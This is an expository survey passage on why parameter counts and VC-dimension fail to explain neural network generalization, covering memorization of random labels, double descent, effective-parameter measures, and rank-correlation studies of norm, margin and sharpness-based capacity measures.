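Far more parameter settings compute nearly the same function than exactly the same one. If the last 10 of the 16 bits in each weight barely affect the predictions, every network has 2^(10N) near-copies. The uniform prior divides its probability among all of them, but the bound for one network uses only that network's share. Rounding merges the near-copies and recovers their combined probability, but the one-bit rows of the table show that rounding each parameter separately is not enough.

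### How many bits it takes to memorize noise

Even a code without duplicates would have to cover the weight settings that memorize. Suppose we replace the labels of m different training pictures with random ones from K equally likely categories, and label all new pictures the same way. Every classifier then has an expected error of 1 − 1/K, because a picture gives no information about its label. A classifier that fits all the training labels has zero training error, so its gap is 1 − 1/K.

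Such a classifier is very unlikely to have a short description in any code that was fixed before the labels were drawn. The m pictures have K^m possible labellings, all equally likely, and each classifier produces exactly one of them. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^k classifiers have descriptions of k bits or fewer. Together they match at most 2^k labellings, so the chance that one of them fits the random labels is at most

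2^k / K^m

If k is 10 bits less than m log2 K, this chance is at most 1 in 1,024. Fitting typical random labels perfectly therefore takes at least about m log2 K bits, which is the length of a plain list of the labels.

Setting L = m log2 K in the square-root bound, and ignoring the small term for δ, gives

gap ≤ sqrt( (ln K) / 2 )

With two categories this is 0.59, the same as for the coin-flip predictors, while the true gap is 0.5. With ten categories it is 1.07, while the true gap is 0.9. In the bound for zero training error, x equals ln K, so 1 − e^(−x) is exactly 1 − 1/K, the true expected error. The theorem is therefore as tight as possible for a memorizer whose description is as short as the counting argument allows. It gives no useful guarantee because the memorizer does no better than guessing on new pictures.

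The parameter code extends this result to every other weight setting. Suppose a network is large enough that, for most labellings of the training pictures, some weight setting fits the labels. Then Nb must be at least about m log2 K. The code gives every setting the same length, so the setting learned from the true labels gets the same bound as the memorizers, at least 0.59 for two categories or 1.07 for ten. The parameter code can only give a useful bound for networks that are too small to memorize random labels, and experiments have shown that ordinary image networks can memorize them.

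The bounds of 12.7 and 168 are larger than memorization alone can explain. At 16 bits per parameter, the convolutional network's code is 140 times as long as a list of its training labels, and the fully connected network's is about 25,000 times as long. Even without this excess, a code that gave every parameter setting the same length would yield a bound of about 1.07, which is still vacuous.

### VC-dimension counts functions but keeps the problem

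One way to eliminate the excess is to count a network's possible labellings instead of its weight settings. The growth function of a class of classifiers is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on a given number of inputs. Two weight settings that give the same labels to all those inputs count once.

With two categories, n inputs have at most 2^n labellings, however many parameters the network has. But if a network can produce all the labellings of 2m inputs, the growth-function bound from Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues is about 3.3, which is also vacuous.

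The VC-dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It measures how much the class can memorize. If it is far above the number of training examples, m, no useful bound on the generalization gap holds for every classifier in the class and every source of data.

For modern networks, the VC-dimension grows with depth as well as with the number of parameters. Most of these networks use units that output a piecewise linear function of their input, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC-dimension of such a network with N parameters and d layers lies between

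c · N d log(N/d) and C · N d log N

for some constants c and C. At a fixed number of parameters, deeper networks can therefore reach a higher VC-dimension. Depth has no such effect if the units output piecewise constant functions, in which case the VC-dimension grows as N log N.

The proof of the lower bound arranges the inputs in a grid and constructs a network that memorizes their labels. A single weight stores all the labels of one column as its binary digits. The first layer selects the weight for the input's column, and the later layers extract its digits, several at a time, until they reach the one for the input's row. Extra layers let the network read more digits from each weight, which is why the VC-dimension grows with the product of N and d.

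The construction needs weights with many digits. A network with N weights of b bits each has at most 2^(Nb) settings, and it needs at least 2^v settings to label v inputs in every possible way. Its VC-dimension is therefore at most Nb, the length of the parameter code in bits.

Dziugaite and Roy calculated the best known upper limits on VC-dimension for six networks, which they had trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and all had test errors below 2%. The limits ranged from 26 million to 187 million, hundreds to thousands of times the number of training images. The limit also depended on depth. A network with 326,000 parameters and two hidden layers had about the same limit as one with 471,000 parameters and a single hidden layer.

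The VC-dimension of a neural network is typically at least as large as its number of parameters, which here already exceeds the number of images. This is stronger evidence that VC bounds fail than a high upper limit on the VC-dimension, because the true value could be much lower than the limit. According to Dziugaite and Roy, 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to make such bounds vacuous on MNIST. Connecting those units to the 784 pixels of an image takes 56,448 weights. They conclude that no explanation that ignores the data can account for the low test errors of their networks.

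### Why the classical penalty suits small models

Neyshabur calls the number of parameters "a very loose upper bound on the capacity" of over-parameterized models, but suggests that it may still give a compact code for under-parameterized ones. Classical statistics supports this suggestion. When a model has few parameters and many observations, the statistical error in each estimated parameter is typically around 1/√m, where m is the number of observations, so further digits would record only noise. Writing a parameter to this precision takes about (1/2) log2 m bits, or 7.8 bits for 50,000 observations. This matches the early formula for minimum description length, which adds a penalty of (N/2) log m to the code length of the data for a model with N parameters.

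Substituting L = (N/2) log2 m into the description-length bound, and leaving out the term for δ, gives

gap ≤ sqrt( N ln m / (4m) )

This bound goes to zero as m grows with N fixed. For ten parameters and 50,000 examples, it is 2.4 percentage points with the δ term included, half its value at 32 bits per parameter. But it is vacuous (above 1) for more than about 18,500 parameters, and it is 8.9 for the convolutional network.

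The derivation of the penalty also fails for large N. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020) stress in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* that the formula applies when the number of parameters is fixed and the number of observations goes to infinity. In that setting, they consider parameter counting well justified for linear regression if the inputs vary about equally in all directions. The test error of ordinary least squares then rises in proportion to N.

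Normalized maximum likelihood, a more modern version of the principle, measures a model's complexity by how many data sets the model could fit. Each possible data set gets a value, which is the highest probability the model can assign to it with any choice of parameters. The complexity is the logarithm of the sum of these values, or of their integral for continuous data. For fixed N and growing m, it is (N/2) log m to a first approximation. But when N exceeds m, it can be infinite. A linear regression with more coefficients than observations can generally fit every data set perfectly, so every data set gets the same value and the integral is infinite. Limiting the range of the observations makes the integral finite, but the complexity then depends only on the size of that range, not on the inputs or N.

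### A complexity measure that grows slowly beyond m

Dwivedi and colleagues propose a replacement complexity measure for linear models, called MDL-COMP. It is based on ridge regression, a form of least squares that adds a penalty for large coefficients. The penalty makes the integral finite, because data sets that only large coefficients can fit contribute very little to it.

Each choice of penalties gives a code for the observations. MDL-COMP is the number of extra bits per observation that the best of these codes uses, compared with a code based on the true distribution, plus the bits for stating the penalties. For a linear model with noise variance σ², it equals

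(1/(2m)) · Σ log( ρ_i + σ²/w_i² ), with i running from 1 to the smaller of m and N

The sum runs over perpendicular directions in input space. The number ρ_i measures how strongly the training inputs vary along direction i, and w_i is the component of the true coefficients in that direction.

The sum never has more than m terms, so once N exceeds m, extra parameters can only change the size of the terms. If the inputs are independent Gaussian values and N is much larger than m, each ρ_i grows in proportion to N. A true signal of fixed strength spreads over N directions, so w_i² shrinks like 1/N. Each term is therefore about log N plus a constant. In simulations with 200 observations, MDL-COMP rose linearly with N up to 200 and only logarithmically after that. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the growth was sometimes not linear even below 200.

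These results follow the field's convention of leaving out the bits needed to state the penalties to a given precision. Dwivedi and colleagues calculate that including those bits would add (N/(2m)) log m per observation when N is below m, which is the same as the classical penalty. When N is above m, they would add log m, which does not depend on N, so the growth with N would still be logarithmic.

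The contrast with parameter counting is greatest for kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Many of these methods are equivalent to linear regression with infinitely many features, so listing the coefficients would take infinitely many bits. MDL-COMP remains finite, and for several common kernels its upper limit goes to zero as m grows. One of the kernels Dwivedi and colleagues examine is the neural tangent kernel, a theoretical model of very wide neural networks. For the ReLU version, adding layers affects the upper limit only through the signal-to-noise ratio.

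MDL-COMP measures extra bits for the observations, so it cannot replace L in the description-length bound. Dwivedi and colleagues prove instead that, without the bits for the penalties, MDL-COMP limits how far the best ridge predictions are from the true noise-free values at the training inputs. The formula contains the true coefficients, which are unknown in practice, so they derived a version that can be computed from data. They used this version to choose the ridge penalty on 19 real data sets. It performed about as well as cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data, and tended to do better when observations were scarce. They leave guarantees for new inputs as an open problem, and they have not defined the measure for classification or for deep networks.

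## Experiments that vary network size and labels

The parameter code's upper bound on the generalization gap grows with the square root of the parameter count N. Actual gaps could have been far below this bound and still have grown with N. Experimenters have tested this by varying the network's size on fixed data, and by varying the labels while keeping the network fixed.

### Oversized networks in the 1990s

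A common rule in the 1990s was that a network should have fewer parameters than training examples. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, tested this rule on data generated by a "teacher" network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output. They gave the teacher random weights and recorded its outputs for 200, 2,000 or 20,000 random input vectors. They then trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units (221 to 1,101 parameters) to reproduce these outputs.

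Ten hidden units are enough to copy the teacher exactly. Yet with 2,000 or 20,000 examples, the networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on both the training examples and new ones. With 200 examples, even the smallest network had more parameters than examples. All the networks predicted poorly in that case, but those with 30 hidden units did best on average.

Lawrence and colleagues also trained networks to recognize ten people from 50 photographs. The networks had between 7,810 and 18,210 weights, and the largest, with 364 weights per photograph, had the lowest training and test errors. Training all of them for twice as long changed little.

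These results are weaker evidence about the gap than they seem, because none of the networks that imitated the teacher reached zero training error, although all of them could have. Lawrence and colleagues suggested that the larger networks predicted better because they were easier to train, and expected the advantage to disappear if the 10-unit networks were trained to zero error. *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, a follow-up by Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, found that networks with excess capacity generalize well with early stopping, which ends training before the network has fully fitted the data.

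### Widening a layer past zero training error

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) kept enlarging networks that already fitted every training example. When training error is zero, the generalization gap equals the expected error, so a lower test error means a smaller gap.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks with one hidden layer on 50,000 MNIST digits and 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with all images shrunk to 100 pixels. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on one small random batch of examples at a time. They didn't stop early or penalize large weights. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. With more units, the test error kept falling, and it didn't rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples.

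The parameter code predicts the opposite. Each hidden unit adds 110 weights, one for each of the 100 pixels and ten outputs, so a network with 32 units has 3,520 weights. If 16 bits per weight are enough, the tightest bound for zero training error limits the expected error to 54% with 32 units, 79% with 64 and 96% with 128.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether the wider networks did better only because they could represent the true rule more closely. They trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced every label in the data with that network's prediction, so that any network at least as wide could represent the rule exactly. When they trained on 2,000 of these relabelled examples, the test error still fell as the networks grew beyond the size needed to reach zero training error. Randomly changing 5% of the labels also caused no significant overfitting.

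They also tried a training method without random batches and got almost identical results, so the randomness of the batches isn't the cause. They think most weight settings that fit the data in a large network would predict badly, and that training finds one that is simple in some other sense. They suggest measuring this simplicity by the norm, which is the overall size of the weights. A wider network may be able to fit the same data with a smaller norm. The width experiments are consistent with this idea but don't test it directly.

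### The same networks with random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10. They then trained the same networks from scratch on the same 50,000 pictures, using the same training settings but random labels.

The table shows their results without regularization (measures against overfitting, such as penalties on large weights). Every network in the table classified all training pictures correctly when the labels were true. The Inception and AlexNet networks are small versions of well-known convolutional networks.

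| Network | Parameters | Gap with true labels (points) | Training accuracy with random labels | Gap with random labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3 | 100% | 90.2 |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 18.0 | 100% | 89.9 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9 | 99.82% | 90.0 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6 | 100% | 89.5 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5 | 99.34% | 88.7 |

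Any bound that depends only on the network and holds for every source of data, such as the parameter code's bound, must allow the gap of about 90 points seen with random labels even when the labels are true. This rules out parameter count and VC-dimension as explanations of Inception's 14-point gap with true labels. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on the given inputs, because these networks fit them almost perfectly. Parameter count also fails to explain the differences between networks trained on true labels. In the table, the three-layer fully connected network has only 5% more parameters than Inception but more than three times the gap.

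Training on the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, and the networks could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

The result nearly carried over to ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels and got 0.11% of new pictures right, about the same as guessing. With true labels, again without regularization, it got 59.8% right.

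Regularization doesn't explain the difference either. The small Inception network reached 89.1% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with cropped copies of the pictures and a penalty on large weights, and 85.8% without either. The large Inception network still learned about 90% of the random ImageNet labels with some regularizers on. AlexNet, however, failed to fit the random labels with the weight penalty.

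Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2m + d weights can produce any desired outputs on m different inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, this is about 103,000 weights. The network first turns each input into a single number. Each hidden unit outputs zero unless this number exceeds the unit's threshold, and there is one threshold just below each input's number. When the inputs are sorted by these numbers, the first input activates only the first unit, whose output weight can be set to give the right answer. The second input activates only one more unit, whose weight can then be set to correct the second answer, and so on through all m inputs.

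### What the random-label experiment leaves open

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment contradicts the idea that training limits a network to a small, simple set of functions, whatever its parameter count. Functions from such a set would have a small gap between training error and error on new pictures. Random labels force the error on new pictures to be high, so the training error would have to be high as well, but it was close to zero.

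This argument applies only if every model in the class gets the same guarantee, as it does under the parameter code. Another code could describe the network trained on true labels in far fewer bits than the one trained on random labels.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which such enormous models are simple. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds already provide one, because they don't penalize a model just for being able to fit noise. He also argues that other kinds of models behave the same way. For example, a degree-150 polynomial with a larger penalty on higher-degree terms fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly.

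Wilson reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with a Gaussian process, a model that starts from a probability distribution over functions. It fits the altered labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. The probability it assigns to the training labels before training falls as more of them are altered. This probability corresponds to a PAC-Bayes bound and, unlike parameter count, depends on the labels.

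### Equal size, different connections

Neyshabur compared image networks that differed in their pattern of connections as well as their number of parameters. The networks were convolutional, locally connected or fully connected. A locally connected network is like a convolutional one, except that units at different positions have separate weights. His deep networks have eight layers of one of these types, followed by two fully connected layers. His shallow networks have one such layer instead of eight.

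| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy, 400 epochs | CIFAR-10 test accuracy, 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional | 1.45 | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Deep locally connected | 3.42 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Deep fully connected | 256 | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| Shallow convolutional | 138 | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Shallow locally connected | 147 | 81.5% | 85.9% |
| Shallow fully connected | 256 | 72.8% | 78.6% |
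| Fully connected, two equal hidden layers | 256 | 69.2% | 75.1% |

The last two networks have the same depth and number of parameters, but the former has many more units in its first hidden layer. After 4,000 epochs, it was 3.5 points more accurate. The difference was nearly 6 points on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but only 0.7 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

Networks of very different sizes can also perform almost equally well. The shallow convolutional network has 40 times as many parameters as the deep locally connected one, but their accuracies differ by one point. At 16 bits per parameter, the bounds on their generalization gaps are 124 for the shallow network and 19.5 for the deep one. Training time also affects accuracy. The shallow fully connected network gained almost 6 points between 400 and 4,000 epochs at the same size.

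These figures are test accuracies, so they measure the gap only to the extent that the networks fitted their training data equally well. They still show that parameter count is a poor guide to which of these networks will predict best.

Neyshabur also found a use for counting parameters. For four architectures, he measured the fewest parameters each needed to reach a set training accuracy. ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, needed the fewest, followed by the deep convolutional network, the shallow convolutional network and the fully connected network with equal hidden layers. When he enlarged all four to about a billion parameters, they ranked in the same order by test accuracy, with ResNet18 the best. This held on all three image collections.

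His explanation is that the accuracy curves of these architectures don't cross as the networks grow, so an architecture that does better when small also does better when large. The evidence covers only four architectures, and he notes that the curves sometimes do cross. The minimum size depends on the data as well as the architecture, because random labels would need larger networks than true ones. However, the minimum size doesn't bound the generalization gap of the billion-parameter network, because the small network that fits the data may compute a different function.

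### Double descent

In some experiments, test error first follows the classical U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as parameters are added. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) called this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, traces similar observations back to 1995.

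In the clearest example, Belkin and colleagues fixed a network's first-layer weights at random values and trained only the output weights on 10,000 MNIST digits. The test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the network could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell below the lowest error reached with fewer than 10,000.

They attribute the peak to the norm of the weights. At the threshold, generally only one setting of the weights fits the data, and those weights may have to be large. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many settings fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest norm. Adding features makes fits with a smaller norm possible. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features looked smoother.

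A smaller norm does not reliably mean a smaller generalization gap. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm method and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the norm from 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The threshold was about 40,000 parameters (4,000 examples times 10 outputs), or about 50 hidden units. By that rule, the MNIST networks of Neyshabur and colleagues would have needed 500,000 parameters to fit their 50,000 digits, but 3,520 weights were enough. One likely reason is that Belkin and colleagues trained with the squared loss, which reaches zero only if every output equals its target, while zero classification error requires only that the correct category score highest.

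In *Deep double descent* (2020), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the finding to modern networks. They defined a model's effective complexity as the largest number of examples that its training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Test error peaks when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so test error can rise and then fall again during a single training run. More data can make a network worse if it brings the number of examples up to the effective complexity.

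Some of these experiments used unusual conditions. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows results for ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 15% of the training labels deliberately made wrong. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), double descent is strongest with added label noise and weaker with early stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such training choices may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally don't find double descent.

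### Counting effective parameters instead

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that, in models other than deep networks, the second descent comes from counting different kinds of parameters together, and so does not contradict the classical idea that complexity eventually hurts.

Curth and colleagues take their simplest case from Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees. That experiment first grows a single tree to as many as 2,000 leaves, then keeps the number of leaves fixed and averages up to 20 trees. Both steps add parameters, but averaging trees makes predictions steadier. Curth and colleagues found that test error followed a U or an L shape when they varied only the number of leaves, and only fell when they varied only the number of trees. They could move or remove the peak in test error by switching earlier from adding leaves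 to adding trees.

The random-feature model contains a similar switch. When there are more features than the m training examples, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to an ordinary regression on only m combinations of the features. Extra features improve these combinations but don't increase the number of coefficients fitted to the labels. Curth and colleagues could again move the peak away from the interpolation threshold, and could also create several peaks.

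They then defined an effective number of parameters. In all these models, the prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights s_1(x) to s_m(x). Averaged over T test inputs, the effective number is

p = (m/T) · Σ ( s_1(x)² + … + s_m(x)² ), with the sum running over the test inputs

Averaging the labels of the k nearest training examples gives each label weight 1/k, so p = m/k. Copying the nearest label (k = 1) therefore counts as m parameters, and averaging all m labels counts as one. For ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than examples, applying the formula for p to the training inputs gives exactly the raw parameter count.

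Beyond the interpolation threshold, p falls on test inputs while the raw parameter count keeps rising. The test-error curves for trees, boosting (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and random features become U-shaped again when plotted against p. The fall in p would not show up if it were measured on the training inputs. In the random-feature model, for example, the prediction at each training input is that input's own label once the fit is exact, so p stays at m.

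Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that this measure, p, is implicitly defined through the generalization error and so could never show double descent. The formula for p uses no test labels, but p is proportional to how much the predictions vary because of noise in the training labels. This variation is part of the test error, so it is not surprising that p and the test error rise and fall together.

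Their own measure doesn't use the error at all. It compares the feature vectors of two random inputs and equals

1 − E[cos² θ]

where θ is the angle between the vectors and E is the average over pairs of inputs. If all the vectors are parallel, the model can't adjust its prediction for one input without changing the others in step, and the measure is 0. For a neural network, the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. They change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average the measure over the training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduce the loss more.

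With this measure, the second descent disappears for neural networks and boosting but remains for random features and forests, two cases in which Curth and colleagues had removed it. On CIFAR-10, a neural network's test error showed double descent as hidden units were added, but the largest networks were less complex by this measure. On MNIST, the second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues had changed how they set the starting weights, so it may partly reflect that change.

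Whether double descent contradicts the classical curve therefore depends on the complexity measure, and the two proposed measures give different results for random features and forests. Neither is a code length, so neither can replace L in the description-length bound.

### One network or an average of many

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, use coding theory to study the double descent peak. They measure loss with cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label), which is proportional to the number of bits an ideal code needs for the labels. They show that the loss of a single trained network exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a sum of terms.

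One term is the smallest excess loss that any predictor could guarantee without knowing which member of the model class produced the data. This term can't decrease when the class grows, because any guarantee for the larger class also holds for the smaller one, so it can't cause the second descent. Another term is the extra loss from using a single fitted network instead of averaging the predictions of many weight settings in proportion to their probability given the data and a prior. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that this extra loss produces most of the peak.

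One experiment used convolutional networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. The best possible prediction for such labels is 10% for every category, which gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303. At the width where their loss peaked, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they were confident in wrong answers. An approximate average over weight settings had a loss of 2.303 at the same width. With 20% random labels, the loss of single networks again peaked, but the loss of the average had no pronounced peak.

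The networks at the random-label peak have roughly 76,000 parameters, based on their published layer sizes. Listing the 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, so the networks begin to memorize all the labels when they have to store a little over two bits per parameter. The parameter code uses 16 or 32 bits per parameter.

Cheng and Spiegel did not measure the separate terms of their bound for these networks, and they did not establish that their sampling of weight settings had converged. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks is a simpler method that also shrinks the peak. With 20% random labels, averaging 32 or more networks removed the peak from the classification error. With entirely random labels, a smaller peak in the cross-entropy remained after averaging 16.

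## Studies that compare capacity measures

Parameter count depends only on a network's architecture, so it is the same whether training found a good solution or a bad one. Other capacity measures depend on the trained weights and can differ between networks of the same size. To compare such measures, researchers train many networks with different settings, compute every measure for each network, and check whether networks with higher values also have larger generalization gaps.

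A measure can fail this comparison in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can be too large to be useful as a bound, like the parameter code's bound of 12.7 on a gap that can't exceed 1. Such a measure can still rank networks correctly, as one equal to a million times the gap would. A measure can also rank networks wrongly, giving higher values to those with smaller gaps. Finally, it can rank them correctly without affecting the gap, because something else changes both.

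### Kendall's rank correlation

Most of these studies score a measure with Kendall's τ, which compares the ranking of networks by the measure with their ranking by generalization gap. Each pair of networks counts as 1 if the one with the higher measure has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 if there is a tie. τ is the average over all pairs. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Because τ depends only on order, it can't show that a measure is numerically too large.

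In this invented example, four networks differ in depth and in learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes.

| Network | Layers | Learning rate | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Low | 16 | 50 |
| B | 2 | High | 14 | 60 |
| C | 8 | Low | 10 | 20 |
| D | 8 | High | 8 | 30 |

The measure ranks four of the six pairs correctly and two (A–B and C–D) wrongly, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. But all four correct pairs compare a shallow network with a deep one, and the measure is wrong whenever the depths are equal. The positive score therefore comes entirely from depth, which affects both the measure and the gap.

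*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second score, Ψ, to limit this problem. Ψ compares only networks that differ in one setting, averages τ for each setting, and then averages over the settings. In the example, the average τ is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so Ψ is 0. In the paper's experiments, a measure that recorded depth and was otherwise random would have had a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

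### Norms, margins and sharpness

Norms measure the size of the weights. The Frobenius norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen an input vector. The path norm is computed by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output, then combining the sizes of these products.

The norm of a classifier's weights means little by itself, because halving all the weights of a simple ReLU network shrinks every category's score by the same factor, which lowers the norm without changing the network's answers. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore compare norms with the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct category exceeds the highest other score. They also warn that training on the cross-entropy loss keeps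 increasing the norm after the training error reaches zero, so the norm by itself then mostly reflects when training stopped.

Sharpness is how much the training loss can rise when every weight changes slightly. It is linked to description length because weights that tolerate larger changes can be written with fewer digits.

Neyshabur and colleagues trained convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with true or random labels, until they made no training errors. Four capacity measures, each a norm divided by the margin, were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of training images. Sharpness failed this test in smaller networks, where it was lower for random labels.

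They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled pictures mixed with a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network classified the 10,000 correctly, but the test error rose with the number of random labels. The norm-based measures rose too, while sharpness was again a poor predictor of the test error.

None of the measures explained why the test error on MNIST keeps falling as a hidden layer grows past the width needed to fit the training data. The norm-based measures fell as the layer grew to 128 units, but the Frobenius norm and one version of the path norm rose beyond that. Another version of the path norm did better, but the capacity bound based on it also contains the number of hidden units, which cancels the improvement. A PAC-Bayes measure that combines sharpness with the norm separated true from random labels better than sharpness alone, but it also stopped tracking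 the test error beyond 128 units.

### A bound that falls with width

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, traced part of the problem with norm-based measures to the random initial weights. A wider layer has more of these weights, so its norm is larger before training begins. But the distance between the first layer's initial and trained weights fell as networks became wider.

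One study introduced a new bound for networks with one hidden layer that uses two numbers for each hidden unit: how far its incoming weights moved during training, and the norm of its outgoing weights. The key term is the sum of the products of these two numbers over all h hidden units. In the study's experiments, each number shrank faster than 1/√h as h grew. Each product therefore shrank faster than 1/h, so the sum fell.

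Experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN tested the bound on networks with 64 to 32,768 hidden units. A network with 128 units could already fit the training data, but larger ones had lower test errors. The new bound was the only one that kept falling as the networks grew, even at about 100 million parameters. The earlier norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose significantly.

The bound's numerical values are still far too large to guarantee anything about the networks in the experiments. Bounds of this kind are roughly √(C/m), where C is the capacity and m is the number of training examples, and C was much larger than m. Neyshabur and colleagues nevertheless consider the bound useful for comparing networks. It correctly predicts the direction in which width affects generalization, which parameter count does not.

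### Scores from thousands of networks

These experiments changed one or two things at a time, whereas Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings together: depth, width, learning rate, batch size, optimization algorithm, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Using three values for each setting gave 3^7 = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeating the experiment and adding SVHN brought the total to more than 10,000.

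The researchers stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. If they had instead trained every network for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss itself would have predicted the generalization gap.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores for some of the more than 40 measures. The last two columns are the parts of Ψ that come from changing only depth or only width.

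| Measure | τ | Ψ | Depth only | Width only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
| VC-dimension estimate | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.17 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.17 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
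| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Relative sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Parameter count ranks these networks worse than chance. The deeper network had the smaller generalization gap in about 95% of pairs that differed only in depth, and the wider one did in about 59% of pairs that differed only in width. Changing any of the other five settings leaves the parameter count unchanged, so the count scores 0 on those.

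The spectral-norm bound did worst, although it uses the trained weights. The distance from the starting weights, which had fallen with width in the networks with one hidden layer, also scored below zero. More dropout usually reduced the gap but increased several of the norms, which should have meant a larger gap.

Relative sharpness did best. Jiang and colleagues computed it by finding the smallest change to the weights, relative to the size of each weight, that raises the training error to about 10%. The smaller this change, the sharper the network. Relative sharpness had a positive score for all seven settings, and its Ψ was higher than the Ψ they got by adding random noise of about 2 percentage points to the true gap. The path norm also had positive scores for all seven, but depth alone accounted for over two fifths of its Ψ.

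The PAC-Bayes and sharpness bounds in the table each combine sharpness and a norm in a fixed formula. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) instead keeps the two separate and tests many definitions of each, because a low score for one formula doesn't show that the two together are uninformative.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a measure still carries information about the gap once one or two settings are known. Parameter count scored zero because depth and width together determine it. The spectral-norm bound scored higher than the other norm-based measures because the test ignores direction, and so counts a measure as informative even if it reliably falls as the gap grows. The researchers describe their scores as only a small step towards identifying causes, and note that they studied small convolutional networks on two image collections.

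### Average success and worst-case success

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging in Ψ. They argue that a theory meant to explain generalization across a range of settings should predict well in all of them, and that a good average can hide complete failures in some.

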